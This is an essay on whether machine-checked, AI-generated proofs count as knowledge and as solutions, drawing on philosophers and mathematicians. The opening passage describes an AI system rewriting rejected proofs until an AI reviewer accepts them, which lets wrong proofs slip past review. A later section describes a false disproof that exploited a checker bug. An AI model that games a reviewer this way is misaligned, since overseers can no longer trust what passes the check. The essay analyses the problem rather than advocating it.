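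A model that reviews a proof written by the same kind of model can still catch slips that vary between attempts, such as a dropped term or a miscopied sign. It is much less likely to catch an error that this kind of model makes every time, such as citing a particular theorem that is not in the literature.

Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system can solve 40 of 100 problems and writes a wrong proof for each of the other 60. An AI reviewer accepts all the right proofs and 10% of the wrong ones. After one attempt at each problem, the reviewer has accepted 40 right proofs and 6 wrong ones, so 87% of the accepted proofs are right. Now suppose the system rewrites each rejected proof until the reviewer accepts it, for up to ten attempts in total. If each new version of a wrong proof has the same 10% chance of being accepted, the reviewer will accept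 wrong proofs for about 39 of the 60 unsolved problems, and only about half of the accepted proofs will be right.

In this example, the system has had more chances to produce an error that the reviewer misses, even though the reviewer is no worse than before. A human expert who then reads only the accepted proofs has a harder job, because every remaining error has already got past one reader. The expert would benefit from knowing how many versions the reviewer had rejected first.

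## Whether anyone knows a theorem that only a machine has checked

By late November 2026, anyone who had followed the checks on Alpöge's code had good reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis. It is less clear whether anyone knew it was true, because nobody had read the whole argument. Philosophers have discussed this kind of case since computers helped to prove the four colour theorem in 1976. They mostly disagree about warrant, the support that turns a true belief into knowledge. If people can get warrant only by reading a proof, a machine's check can't be the final arbiter.

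### Tymoczko's argument

Thomas Tymoczko published the best-known argument in 1979. In outline:

1. Mathematicians know a theorem by reasoning alone only if somebody can survey its proof, which means looking it over and checking it from start to finish.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the four colour proof.
3. Mathematicians therefore accept that part because a machine ran and gave a certain result, which is the kind of evidence an experiment provides.
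4. So they know the theorem only empirically, and if they call the argument a proof, they have changed what the word means.

The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote Tymoczko as saying that knowledge of a theorem only a machine has checked is subject to the "uncertainty of our instruments, computer and program". Tymoczko also imagined a Martian genius called Simon, so reliable that other Martians write "Simon says" in their proofs where they can't follow a step. According to Celebratio Mathematica, some mathematicians similarly objected that the four colour proof amounted to "the computer says", and asked how that differed from believing a theorem because von Neumann says it is true.

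The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying an argument is how people find out whether it is a proof, not part of what makes it one. If computers give mathematicians another way to find out, then mathematicians have changed how they check proofs without changing their concept of proof. This answers Tymoczko's claim about the meaning of "proof", but people would still be relying on a machine to have worked properly.

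Other critics pointed out that ordinary mathematics also relies on physical things working properly. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper needs the ink to stay put and has to copy each digit correctly. If that makes the result empirical, then much of traditional mathematics is empirical too. Edward Swart argued in a 1980 article, which won an award from the Mathematical Association of America, that all mathematical truths are a priori, or independent of observation, however people reach them. But a person can learn an a priori truth by observation, as when someone reads on a calculator that 17 × 23 = 391. Swart also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem.

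In *Proofs versus experiments*, Secco and Pereira return to surveyability with a distinction from Wittgenstein. Roughly, an experiment shows what happened, while a proof shows what had to happen. A kernel's run resembles both. Somebody had to observe that con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof on 20 November, but whether Lean's rules permit each step is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on any run.

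A reader can open and read any of the roughly 819,000 theorems and lemmas in Alpöge's proof, but this gives little assurance about the whole. If exactly one lemma were faulty, a reader who picked 1,000 at random would have about one chance in 800 of finding it. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, make the same objection to sampling much larger computer proofs. One of their examples is the 2016 solution of the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, whose certificate takes up about 200 terabytes and takes a computing cluster two days to process. Tymoczko was right that nobody can survey such a proof. The dispute is over whether accepting it anyway reduces mathematics to experiment.

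### Burge's comparison with memory and testimony

The philosopher Tyler Burge denied in 1998 that relying on a computer makes mathematical knowledge empirical. His argument begins with memory. Someone who reaches step 40 of a proof relies on having proved step 12 earlier, but doesn't add "my memory is reliable" as a premise. Memory preserves the earlier result along with whatever supported it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he calls this "purely preservative memory" and thinks all reasoning over time depends on it. Few people would say that a 40-step proof gives only empirical knowledge just because the reader's brain had to work properly.

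Burge thought that accepting another person's word could work in the same way. People are entitled to believe what someone presents as true unless they have a reason for doubt, even if they can't explain why that person is reliable. Malmgren (2006) explains that, on this view, if the speaker knows something a priori and all goes well, the listener comes to know it a priori too, just as the speaker's later self does by remembering it. Duede and Davey (2024) report in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that Burge applied this to Appel and Haken's program and concluded that it gave people an a priori warrant for the four colour theorem. They add that, strictly, the program supports only the claim that every graph on a certain list has the required property, and the rest of the proof is human mathematics.

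Burge later withdrew part of this view. By 2013 he thought it had been a large mistake to say that testimony could give purely a priori knowledge, because a listener has to see or hear the words, so perception supplies some of the support. The same reasoning applies to reading on a screen that a kernel has accepted a proof. But it also applies to a mathematician who takes a lemma from a journal without working through its proof, so it doesn't make machine-checked theorems a special case.

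A harder problem is that memory and testimony pass on support that somebody already had. No person had worked through the Riemann proof when Alpöge released it, and a kernel doesn't understand mathematics, so it is unclear who could have had the original knowledge.

Duede and Davey argue that Appel and Haken's program could give a priori knowledge because it automated reasoning people already knew how to do. In the 2025 Cambridge University Press version, they say the opacity of modern AI models is an obstacle to such knowledge. Nobody can trace how a language model reached its conclusion, so its output alone is not enough. But if a proof checker accepts the model's proof, people can know the theorem a priori even though they can't check the proof themselves or follow how the model found it. This is a reasonable account of Lean's kernel, since people wrote its rules and can apply them by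 hand to a theorem as small as `swap`.

Duede is also one of the authors who called the Riemann proof an empty triumph, but the two positions are compatible. De Toffoli and Duede (*After Math*, 2026) grant that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result "secures certainty" but complain that it doesn't supply understanding. Two prominent critics of unread proofs therefore accept that a machine check can show that a theorem is true.

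### Relying on people who checked

Most people who believe a theorem have never checked its proof by any method. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) defends such belief by arguing that if one person has good reason to think another has good reason to believe something, then the first does too, even without seeing or understanding the evidence. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or only the group knows in such cases.

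The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fits this description well. About a hundred mathematicians each understood part of it, and together they understood nearly all of it. The Riemann proof doesn't fit, because in November there were many steps that nobody understood. Sutherland had a different kind of evidence, since he knew which programs he had run, on which files, and with what results. People who trusted him were relying on someone who had tested the proof but couldn't have explained it.

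Even people who think proofs need human readers rely on others in this way. In 1979, Richard Lipton and two co-authors argued that a community comes to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using its proof. In *the four color theorem* (2009), Lipton writes that he believes the theorem without knowing the proof first-hand, partly because he knows Appel's son. This is not irrational, but a program that anyone can rerun is better evidence than a personal connection.

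Benjamin Friedman, writing for Proofs and Prompts, says he believes results verified in Lean but considers this "basically an appeal to authority". He follows Descartes's method of accepting a claim only after trying hard to doubt it. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, that a straight line can cross a circle at no more than two points. Someone who tries to picture a third crossing and fails becomes convinced. Learning that Lean's kernel has accepted a proof doesn't give anyone this experience, so Friedman says he won't know whether OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself.

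By this standard, mathematicians don't know many of the theorems they cite. Friedman might accept that, since he recommends scepticism as a way of doing mathematics. His advice is good for someone trying to learn a proof, but the standard is too strict as an account of knowledge, because hardly anyone would know the classification of finite simple groups.

The phrase "appeal to authority" also covers two different situations. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's announcement that it has "full confidence" in the proof. A reader who believes the hypothesis because of that announcement is taking experts at their word. Sutherland was more like someone reading a thermometer. He could compare several checkers, test whether they rejected false proofs, and look up the exact step where one reported an error.

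### Proofs that convince without trust

Mathematicians sometimes refuse to call an argument a proof even when it is extremely reliable. Kenny Easwaran discusses an example in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009). To test whether a large odd number n is prime, a computer can choose a smaller number at random and do a short calculation with it. A prime always passes. A number that isn't prime passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices. If n isn't prime, the chance that it passes 20 independent tests is therefore at most

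(1/4)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,100,000,000,000.

Few published proofs are that reliable, yet 20 passes don't count as a proof that n is prime. According to Easwaran, this is because a reader who sees the 20 chosen numbers can't tell whether the author picked them at random or searched for numbers that let n pass, and so has to trust the author. Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a competent reader can become convinced just by considering its steps. De Toffoli and Duede describe the same ideal when they write that a person can in principle check a proof alone, "without having to trust anyone else."

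Alpöge's code meets part of this demand. The kernel's check does not depend on his honesty, on how Claude found the argument, or on how many attempts failed first. The files contain every step, but at 17 million lines they are far too long for a reader to consider without a computer.

The compact edition, released five days later, would take a reader about 235 days at one minute per line, eight hours a day. A minute may not be enough, since one line of Lean can depend on a long chain of earlier results, but a small team of determined specialists could plausibly finish. A theorem's proof can therefore be far too long for people to read one week and short enough the next. Yu and Jia suspected that AI proofs would be hard to shorten in this way, because removing any step might break the verification, but this shorter version still passed the kernels' checks.

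Transferability matters because it lets sceptics protect themselves against a dishonest or mistaken author. A check that anyone can repeat gives them much of that protection, provided they trust the computer. If mathematicians insisted on strict transferability, in which one person considers every step, they would also have to give up the classification of finite simple groups and papers whose twenty authors each understand only one part.

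### Running a check again as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians gain confidence in a proof when they read it, criticise it, simplify it, teach it and use its ideas elsewhere, not from the written proof alone. They thought formal verifications of computer programs could never produce the same confidence, because the verifications were so long and tedious that nobody would want to do any of this with them.

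DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply the argument to AI proofs. They say a machine-checked proof that nobody can read conveys one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". They challenge AI companies to choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the result and answer questions from the floor. Their paper is dated 18 November. Alpöge released the Riemann proof two days later, and by his own account he could not yet answer every question about it. DeMillo and Lipton had also predicted that for truly interesting theorems formal provers "will always report *FAILED*", but the kernels accepted the Riemann proof almost at once.

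Fukui thinks the 1979 paper was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would end up. What happened after Alpöge's release supports this. People looked for tampering, restated the hypothesis in a clean file, connected it to inequalities about whole numbers, and published a much shorter proof. They were doubting, simplifying and using the result, though mostly by working on code with AI's help. Teaching lagged, since by early December nobody had explained the hardest part in full.

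Repeating the same check is a small part of this process, and having many people do it adds less than one might expect. If fifty people run the same kernel on the same file, they can expose a faulty computer, a missing file or a false report, but not a bug in the kernel, because all fifty will get the same wrong answer.

Jordi Vallverdú's *Where Does Mathematical Warrant Live?* (2026) helps to explain why. Vallverdú argues, in Fukui's summary, that support for a mathematical result belongs to the parts of a "warrant architecture" rather than to the proof as a whole. The Riemann result had at least four such parts:

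| Part | What could be wrong | What reduces the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | It differs from the Riemann hypothesis | Experts read it and its definitions |
| Logic | Lean's rules contradict one another | Logicians relate them to set theory |
| Checkers | The proof exploits a fault in every checker used | More people write checkers independently |
| Runs | A computer failed or a report is false | More people repeat the check |

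If s, l, c and r are the chances of these four failures, the chance that at least one has occurred is at most s + l + c + r. Repeating the run reduces only r. One expert who notices a mistake in the statement is therefore more useful than a hundred extra runs.

This division also bears on Hardwig's question of who knows the theorem. Loeffler and Stoll could vouch for the definition of the zeta function, Breitner for a checker, and Sutherland for the runs. Each had good reasons to trust the others. If knowledge can rest on evidence that other people hold, all four knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Otherwise, only the group knew it, and its members' combined evidence was about the checking procedure, since none of them had the argument itself.

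### Who checks the checker?

A common argument for human verification starts from the fact that checkers are programs too:

1. A machine check supports a theorem only if people have reason to trust the checker.
2. If their reason is that another program approved the checker, they need a reason to trust that program.
3. They can't go on adding programs for ever.
4. So people must finally trust something that no program has approved.

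DeMillo and Lipton point out that Lean's kernel depends on the compiler that built it and the operating system it runs on. They cite a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compromised compiler can put a fault into a program even when the program's source code shows no sign of it. Yu and Jia extend the concern to the hardware, where a flaw in Intel's 1994 Pentium chip made some divisions come out wrong. They call the problem a "recursive dependency on unverifiable verifiers".

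The conclusion that people have to trust something is true, but it doesn't follow that they have to read the proof. They could instead read the statement, the rules of the logic and the code of a small checker. The argument also applies to human readers, since someone who trusts a referee can still ask who checked the referee. Nick Katz listened to Wiles's lectures on Fermat's Last Theorem without noticing the flaw that he later found as a referee.

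DeMillo and Lipton also overstate how much someone must trust to accept a Lean proof. They say that person must trust both the AI model that produced the argument and the translation into Lean. But if the model reasons badly or translates a step wrongly, the kernel rejects the proof. The exception is a mistake that changes the statement, which people check separately. They further claim that the checker nanoda missed the false Collatz disproof because it shared "architectural blind spots" with Lean's kernel. But Lean's developers reported in their release note that the disproof exploited a separate, unrelated bug in nanoda.

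Their most serious worry is that one false lemma in a shared library such as Mathlib could let people prove every statement, including false ones, which they call a "Single Point of Collapse". The logic is right, and prose mathematics is less vulnerable to this because mathematicians don't deliberately derive nonsense from a mistaken lemma. But formal libraries are much easier to repair. Once developers fix a kernel, they can run all of Mathlib through it again in minutes and see which proofs fail. Nobody can do this with the journals, where a false lemma may support later papers for decades.

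In a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a way to shorten the chain. He argued that the four colour proof should use computers more, and that the goal should be a single run of a program, together with a proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs yes. A proof checker could check that proof too. Breitner's con-leche comes close to this plan, since it has a proof that anything it accepts is sound.

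Yu and Jia would keep people more closely involved. They propose requiring every proof to have a simplified version for each verifier, whether a person or a program. The simplified version must take the verifier no more than a set amount of time or effort, differ from the original by no more than the verifier can tolerate, and pass the verifier's check. In their sketch of how this might work, cryptographic hashes replace the parts that a verifier skips. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so it can show that the skipped part is unchanged, but not that its reasoning is correct. A person who accepted the simplified version would still depend on a machine for everything left out. Yu and Jia also admit that there is no standard measure of how far a simplified proof departs from the original.

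The regress argument therefore supports a limited form of human verification, in which people examine the statement, the checker and how others ran it. It gives no reason to require that a person follow every step of the proof.

### When experts accept a proof that fails to formalise

Checks sometimes conflict, and then somebody has to decide which one to believe. If experts have accepted a prose proof but a team can't turn it into a formal one, the experts may be wrong. Peter Scholze, quoted in Commelin (2023), recalls that top mathematicians accepted his full proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture, a problem in arithmetic geometry, before the proof turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

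But a failed formalisation doesn't show that the experts are wrong, because a kernel's rejection of one proof doesn't rule out others. The next step should depend on why the team failed.

If a formalization stalls because the library lacks the necessary definitions or the team runs out of money, that gives no one a reason to change their mind about the theorem. The experts' judgement is as reliable as it was before.

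If the team finds a step that nobody can prove, they should state it as a separate claim, as Fukui did with the magic-square argument. The experts can then try to prove it. They may answer that the claim is obvious, and sometimes they will be right, but someone should be able to write down a proof of an obvious claim. Until someone does, mathematicians should treat the theorem as conditional on that claim, however many experts approved the paper.

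The team may instead prove that the step is false. If the formal claim matches the one in the paper, the published argument fails, even if experts approved it. The theorem may still be true. When Axiom's team found false steps in the classification of finite simple groups, they fixed the arguments and the classification still held.

Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that being formalisable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. Voevodsky's paper with the false lemma illustrates why it isn't necessary, since a weaker lemma was enough for all the applications. Mathematicians can keep studying a flawed paper for its ideas while withdrawing the claim that it proves its theorem.

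### When a kernel accepts what experts think is false

The false Collatz disproof is an example of the opposite conflict. Experts generally expected the Collatz conjecture to be true but had no proof. Their expectation was a reason to suspect the disproof, but it couldn't identify the error. Kiran Gopinathan's short proof of `False` settled the matter by showing that the fault was in the kernel. The conjecture was open again, with no new evidence either way.

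Experts who have an actual argument against a machine-checked theorem can make the conflict just as plain. Suppose Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of a statement P, and the experts formalise their own argument that P is false. In Lean, two lines combine the results:

```
theorem conflict (P : Prop) (h : P) (k : ¬P) : False :=
  k h
```

Here h is the proof of P and k is the experts' proof that P is false, so together they prove `False`. If the kernel accepts both, either it has a bug or the axioms contradict one another, and nobody should rely on either result until someone finds out which. If the kernel rejects k, the experts learn which step they need to defend.

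Experts who have only a strong feeling that the theorem is false can't do this, but their doubts still justify a search for an error. They can reread the statement for a mistake, run newer and more independent checkers, and look for unusual code. They can also try to shorten the proof, since a trick that makes the kernel accept an invalid proof of one theorem will often prove `False` directly.

The more surprising the theorem is, the longer they should search. Nearly everyone expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so the kernels' result agreed with a large body of other evidence. If the same kernels had accepted a disproof, a hidden bug would have been a more likely explanation, and a day of checking would not have been enough.

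If the search finds a fault, someone who understands the rules the kernel's designers intended has to decide whether the kernel departs from them and so has a bug. Human judgement does override the machine here, but the experts must be able to point to the fault. If their disbelief were enough, they could also have rejected the correct disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which went against what Erdős had expected since 1946.

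## Whether a proof nobody understands solves the problem

Experts who doubt a machine-checked theorem can look for a fault in its statement or in the checker. Other critics accept that the theorem is true but deny that the problem is solved, because nobody can explain why the theorem is true. In the early 1990s, long before AI could write proofs, mathematicians were arguing about what proofs are for.

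### What Thurston and his critics wanted from proofs

Jaffe and Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical mathematics*, argued that proofs make mathematical claims reliable, as experiments do for claims in physics, and that the search for a proof often produces new insights. They worried about mathematicians who announced theorems based on intuition and never supplied the details. Such an announcement can create a "dead area", because colleagues can't rely on the result but would get little credit for proving a theorem already credited to someone else. One of their examples was the topologist William Thurston's theorem about the geometry of certain three-dimensional spaces. Thurston never fully published the proof, and they wrote that for many researchers the claim became "a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

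Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, argued that a mathematician's real job is to advance human understanding. His example was the derivative, which can be understood as the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, or the straight line that best fits a curve near a point. Each picture helps with different problems, though formal definitions tend to hide the differences between them. Thurston also thought the controversy over the four colour theorem arose because people wanted a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

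Early in his career, Thurston proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved so much so quickly that it hurt the field. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to avoid the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed that plenty of interesting questions remained. He thought people left partly because his papers were hard to learn from, and partly because he had assumed they wanted only answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject and prove theorems of their own. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people.

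*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget that he was defending his own work. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn said he had described the understanding a teacher wants students to have. They thought he had avoided their main concerns, which were whether authors are honest about what they have proved and whether the written record is reliable.

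One of Thurston's own examples supports that complaint. In his essay, which the journal received in October 1993, he wrote that experts quickly came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The experts were right about the theorem, but the proof they believed contained the flaw that Nick Katz's questions exposed, which shows that people can understand a proof's ideas well and still miss a gap in it.

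Jaffe and Quinn worried about insights that lacked complete proofs. Critics in 2026 had the opposite worry, that a proof could be complete and offer no insight. Thurston had thought writing formal proofs by computer was worthwhile, but he considered such proofs out of reach and mostly irrelevant "for the present."

### The Navier–Stokes proof as a test case

OpenAI's proof that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed grow without bound consists of 166 pages of prose and 616,000 lines of Lean code. The mathematician Gamburd (2026) notes in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that by 20 September, twelve days after its release, nobody had publicly said they had read all of it. But on 17 September, someone had reported rebuilding the code, replaying the proof and auditing its axioms. Outsiders therefore had evidence that the proof was valid before any of them was known to have read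 it all.

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used AI to prove a related result about the Euler equations. According to Gamburd, they had a proof on 15 August and a Lean check a week later. Terence Tao reported that Buckmaster then explained the main ideas to him in a half-hour phone call. The written version would have been little help, since the pair called their first draft the worst piece of mathematical writing they had come across.

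Their work extends a method of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and an outline of that method is an example of what someone can convey in half an hour. The method starts with a flow that squeezes fluid towards a point in one direction and stretches it away in another. It then adds a small disturbance near that point, then a much smaller one, and so on without end. An expert who has heard this knows roughly what the long calculations must prove, for instance that the outside force stays smooth after infinitely many additions.

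The comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI's proof. Tao is an expert on these equations, and half an hour was enough for him to grasp a strategy but not to check a proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also worked on such problems for a year and had had their new proof for about three weeks, while OpenAI's had been public for only twelve days when Gamburd finished the essay. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI's proof follows the same programme as theirs, though this is disputed. If he is right, experts already know much of what they need to understand OpenAI's proof. The phone call shows that people can make sense of a badly written AI proof when someone who knows the problem works through it.

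### Is an unexplained proof incomplete?

De Toffoli and Duede distinguish intelligible proofs from logical ones, whose validity a machine can check. In the past, the two usually came together, because nobody could construct a huge logical proof without first having some of the ideas that made the theorem true. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. They compare the result to the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which announces that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42. They conclude that OpenAI has given an answer, but that a solution has to be both logically correct and intelligible. They quote the Clay Mathematics Institute's page on the problem, according to which a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding."

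Tao reached a similar position in a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. The written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), divides the work of solving a problem into five stages:

1. Find a proof.
2. Verify it.
3. Explain it clearly.
4. Have other mathematicians digest and accept it.
5. Work it into the textbooks, often with a better proof than the original.

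Mathematicians used to be able to judge progress by counting solved problems, because anyone who solved a hard one had usually developed new techniques and trained students along the way. If AI companies aim only to raise the count, it can rise without new techniques or trained students. Tao therefore proposes that authors should not publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He adds that mathematicians should regard a proof as "incomplete" if nobody can properly explain it, even when a machine has checked every step.

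Under Tao's rule, the Riemann hypothesis proof was incomplete when Alpöge released it. But mathematicians normally call a proof incomplete when a step is missing, as one was from the classification of finite simple groups until 2004, and Alpöge's code had every step. Readers told that the proof is "incomplete" may conclude that the hypothesis could still be false, which the rule does not imply. "Proved but not yet explained" would be clearer. The same wording would clear up much of the dispute over De Toffoli and Duede's conclusion, since they accept that the Lean proof secures certainty.

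On 11 September, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They describe problem-solving as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They say that solving a famous problem used to start a long process of talks, discussions and simplifications, after which a student could learn the solution from a textbook. They fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground". Thurston's experience with foliations makes this fear plausible. He recalled that his rapid results led other mathematicians to leave the field, though this is a single case and his own recollection.

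Gamburd goes further and calls a statement "revealed" if it is certifiably true but none of its believers can comprehend it, and they accept it on the authority of whoever or whatever certified it. Gamburd compares such theorems to medieval articles of faith and would count nothing as mathematics until a person understands it and can show someone else why it is true.

Gamburd says the authority belongs to the proof checker and the company that owns the AI. But OpenAI published its Lean code, so people can check it without relying on the company, as the outside audit in September showed. The comparison with faith applies only to people who accept the certificate without checking it.

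### The case for accepting it anyway

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, declined to sign the medallists' statement and disputes its account of what mathematics is for. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that end, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problems for the help they give. He thinks the letter could be read as implying that some mathematicians, including him, have the wrong temperament. If he is right, no single purpose of mathematics can decide whether an unexplained proof counts as a solution.

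Mathematicians can also use a theorem without knowing why it is true. The random test for prime numbers that Kenny Easwaran discussed shows how. A number that isn't prime can pass this test for some choices of the smaller number. Gary Miller and Eric Bach showed that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions is true, an odd number n that isn't prime must fail for some choice no larger than

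2(log n)²,

where log is the natural logarithm. A computer can simply try them all. For a 100-digit number that means at most about 106,000 short calculations, and a number that passes every one is certainly prime. Whoever runs the test needs to know that the hypothesis is true, but not why.

Mathematicians have other ways to prove that a 100-digit number is prime, so this gain is small. But Jaffe and Quinn noted in 1993 that some papers assume the Riemann hypothesis and work out what follows. If these papers assumed no more than Alpöge proved, their results became unconditional as soon as his proof was accepted, without anyone having to understand it.

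In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Cohn (2026) doubts that answers are worth much by themselves. He argues that people who lack the relevant understanding usually don't ask the question whose answer would help them most, and that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". His argument is too pessimistic about the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had spent decades working out what would follow from it, but it is more convincing for Navier–Stokes. Someone who learns only that some smooth force can make a fluid blow up still needs the construction in the proof to find out which forces do so and what happens to the fluid as it approaches the blowup.

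Understanding may also come later. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) observes that his proof is now essentially forgotten, while Évariste Galois's framework transformed algebra. If mathematicians had waited for the best explanation before counting the problem as solved, they would have denied Abel's achievement. But Abel understood his own proof, so the example only shows that someone can find a better explanation later. It doesn't show that somebody will always explain a proof that nobody understood at first.

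Jack Thorne lectured on the Riemann proof eleven days after its release, which is an encouraging early sign. But the hardest part still lacked a full explanation, and the people best able to write one may have little reason to. Cohn says the mathematical community gives less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it. Jaffe and Quinn blamed the same problem for dead areas of mathematics, and they proposed reserving a large share of the credit for whoever supplied the missing proof. For AI proofs, the equivalent would be to reserve that share for whoever supplies the missing explanation.

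In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that human mathematics never met the standard that critics demand of AI. Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and no individual can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups. Gamburd's answer is that when mathematicians cite a result they haven't checked, they trust that anyone with enough training could read its proof, which nobody could do if the proof were unreadable.

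This is a good reason to treat unread proofs differently from unreadable ones, but a proof can move from one category to the other, as Alpöge's may have done when Anthropic released the compact edition. But shortening a proof doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. Gamburd mentions a machine proof that derives the group axioms from a single axiom. It is only thirty lines long, yet no one can follow any two consecutive lines.

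Some theorems may have no short proof. No formula can take the length of a provable statement and give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one existed, a computer could try every proof up to the limit and, if none worked, report that the statement was unprovable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide whether any given statement is provable. Even if the limit is set at 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a statement of n symbols, some provable statement will need a longer proof.

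Anyone who counts only intelligible proofs may therefore have to leave some provable statements unsolved for ever. How much this matters is unclear, because the argument doesn't show that mathematicians care about any of these statements. A very long proof can also have a short explanation. The computer's part of the four colour proof is too long to follow by hand, but its strategy takes a paragraph to describe. Asking for an explanation of the strategy is more reasonable than requiring a person to follow every step.

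Nguyen thinks truth has value even where understanding is impossible, and calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Hales, who spent years getting a machine to check his proof, says he cares about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. An engineer who depends on a theorem is better off with a checked proof that nobody understands than with an elegant one that has a gap.

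### How to test whether someone understands a proof

A kernel returns the same result no matter who runs it. If journals or prize committees also required understanding, they would need a way to recognise it.

Tao's test is an expert-level talk, where the audience can interrupt, so a speaker who has only memorised a summary is likely to be caught out. But Thurston thought that most of the audience at an average mathematics talk gets little from it, and that only the few people close to the field ask questions, sometimes just to avoid embarrassment. The right length for an explanation also depends on who is listening. At a 1980 workshop, Thurston could explain parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and for other parts it was the other way round. A fair test would need an audience of specialists who had studied the result and wanted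 to find fault with it.

Even a very good talk is weak evidence that a proof is correct, since Katz heard Wiles's lectures without noticing the flaw. A talk and a check by a proof assistant's kernel can't replace each other, because the talk tests whether the speaker understands the ideas, while the kernel tests whether the steps follow.

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, suggest what an examiner could ask about. They say a proof gives insight when it shows which parts are crucial, which are new, and which are routine. Someone who knows this can predict what will happen if the theorem changes slightly. For example, the usual proof that √2 is irrational assumes that √2 = p/q in lowest terms, so p² = 2q² and 2 divides p². The key step is that 2 must then divide p. It follows that 2 divides q as well, which contradicts the choice of lowest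 terms.

A teacher could then ask a student why the same argument doesn't prove that √4 is not a fraction. A student who has only memorised the proof may be stuck, while one who understands it will point to the step that fails: 4 can divide p² without dividing p, as it does when p = 2. An examiner could question the presenter of an AI proof in the same way, by removing an assumption and asking which step fails. Experts could then confirm the answer, in some cases with Lean.

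A stronger test of understanding is to use the method on a new problem. Will Sawin passed this test when he improved the AI construction for Erdős's unit distance problem. Using only the theorem isn't enough, since the primality test relies on the generalised Riemann hypothesis without using its proof. Simplifying a proof is weaker evidence, because AI can now do that too, as it did with the Riemann proof. AI may soon adapt methods just as easily, and then a new result would show understanding only if a person could explain how the adaptation worked.

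Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes a standard for explanations in *If math is more than proof* (2026). A "motivated explanation" shows how anyone would think of the idea. A proof may begin with a strange definition and justify it only by what follows, but a motivated explanation must present the problem before the definition that solves it. Readers can check each new idea by asking whether it is clear where it came from. Sanderson admits that this will never be as clear-cut as checking a proof: "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." Gamburd quotes a related test from Gowers, which is that the methods in AI mathematics should be new and surprising but seem natural with hindsight.

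The theta lifts in the Riemann proof would be a good place to apply both standards. A reader can learn what each lift does from a definition, but a motivated explanation would also have to show why someone looking for a bound on sums over primes would try a chain of them.

### Could an AI write the explanation?

The mathematician M. Levent Doğan, writing in the same collection as Nguyen, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without also learning to explain them. The critics' argument doesn't rule out an AI that can do both. De Toffoli and Duede want ideas that people can grasp and use, and people can get those from a text whether a human or an AI wrote it. If a mathematician learned the Riemann proof from an AI-written guide, gave a clear talk on it and answered hard questions, that would satisfy Tao's test.

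In 2026, AI was much worse at explaining proofs than at proving theorems. Cohn calls many AI-written proofs "math slop", full of elaborate calculations and unnecessary complications, even when they contain important new ideas. Tao finds that AI texts often dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the most interesting ones. The First Proof referees found the same. Tao expects models to improve, but he thinks a proof can be too polished. Human authors often leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show the reader where to slow down. As a young mathematician, Tao scribbled frustrated notes all over a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and eventually he sought them out.

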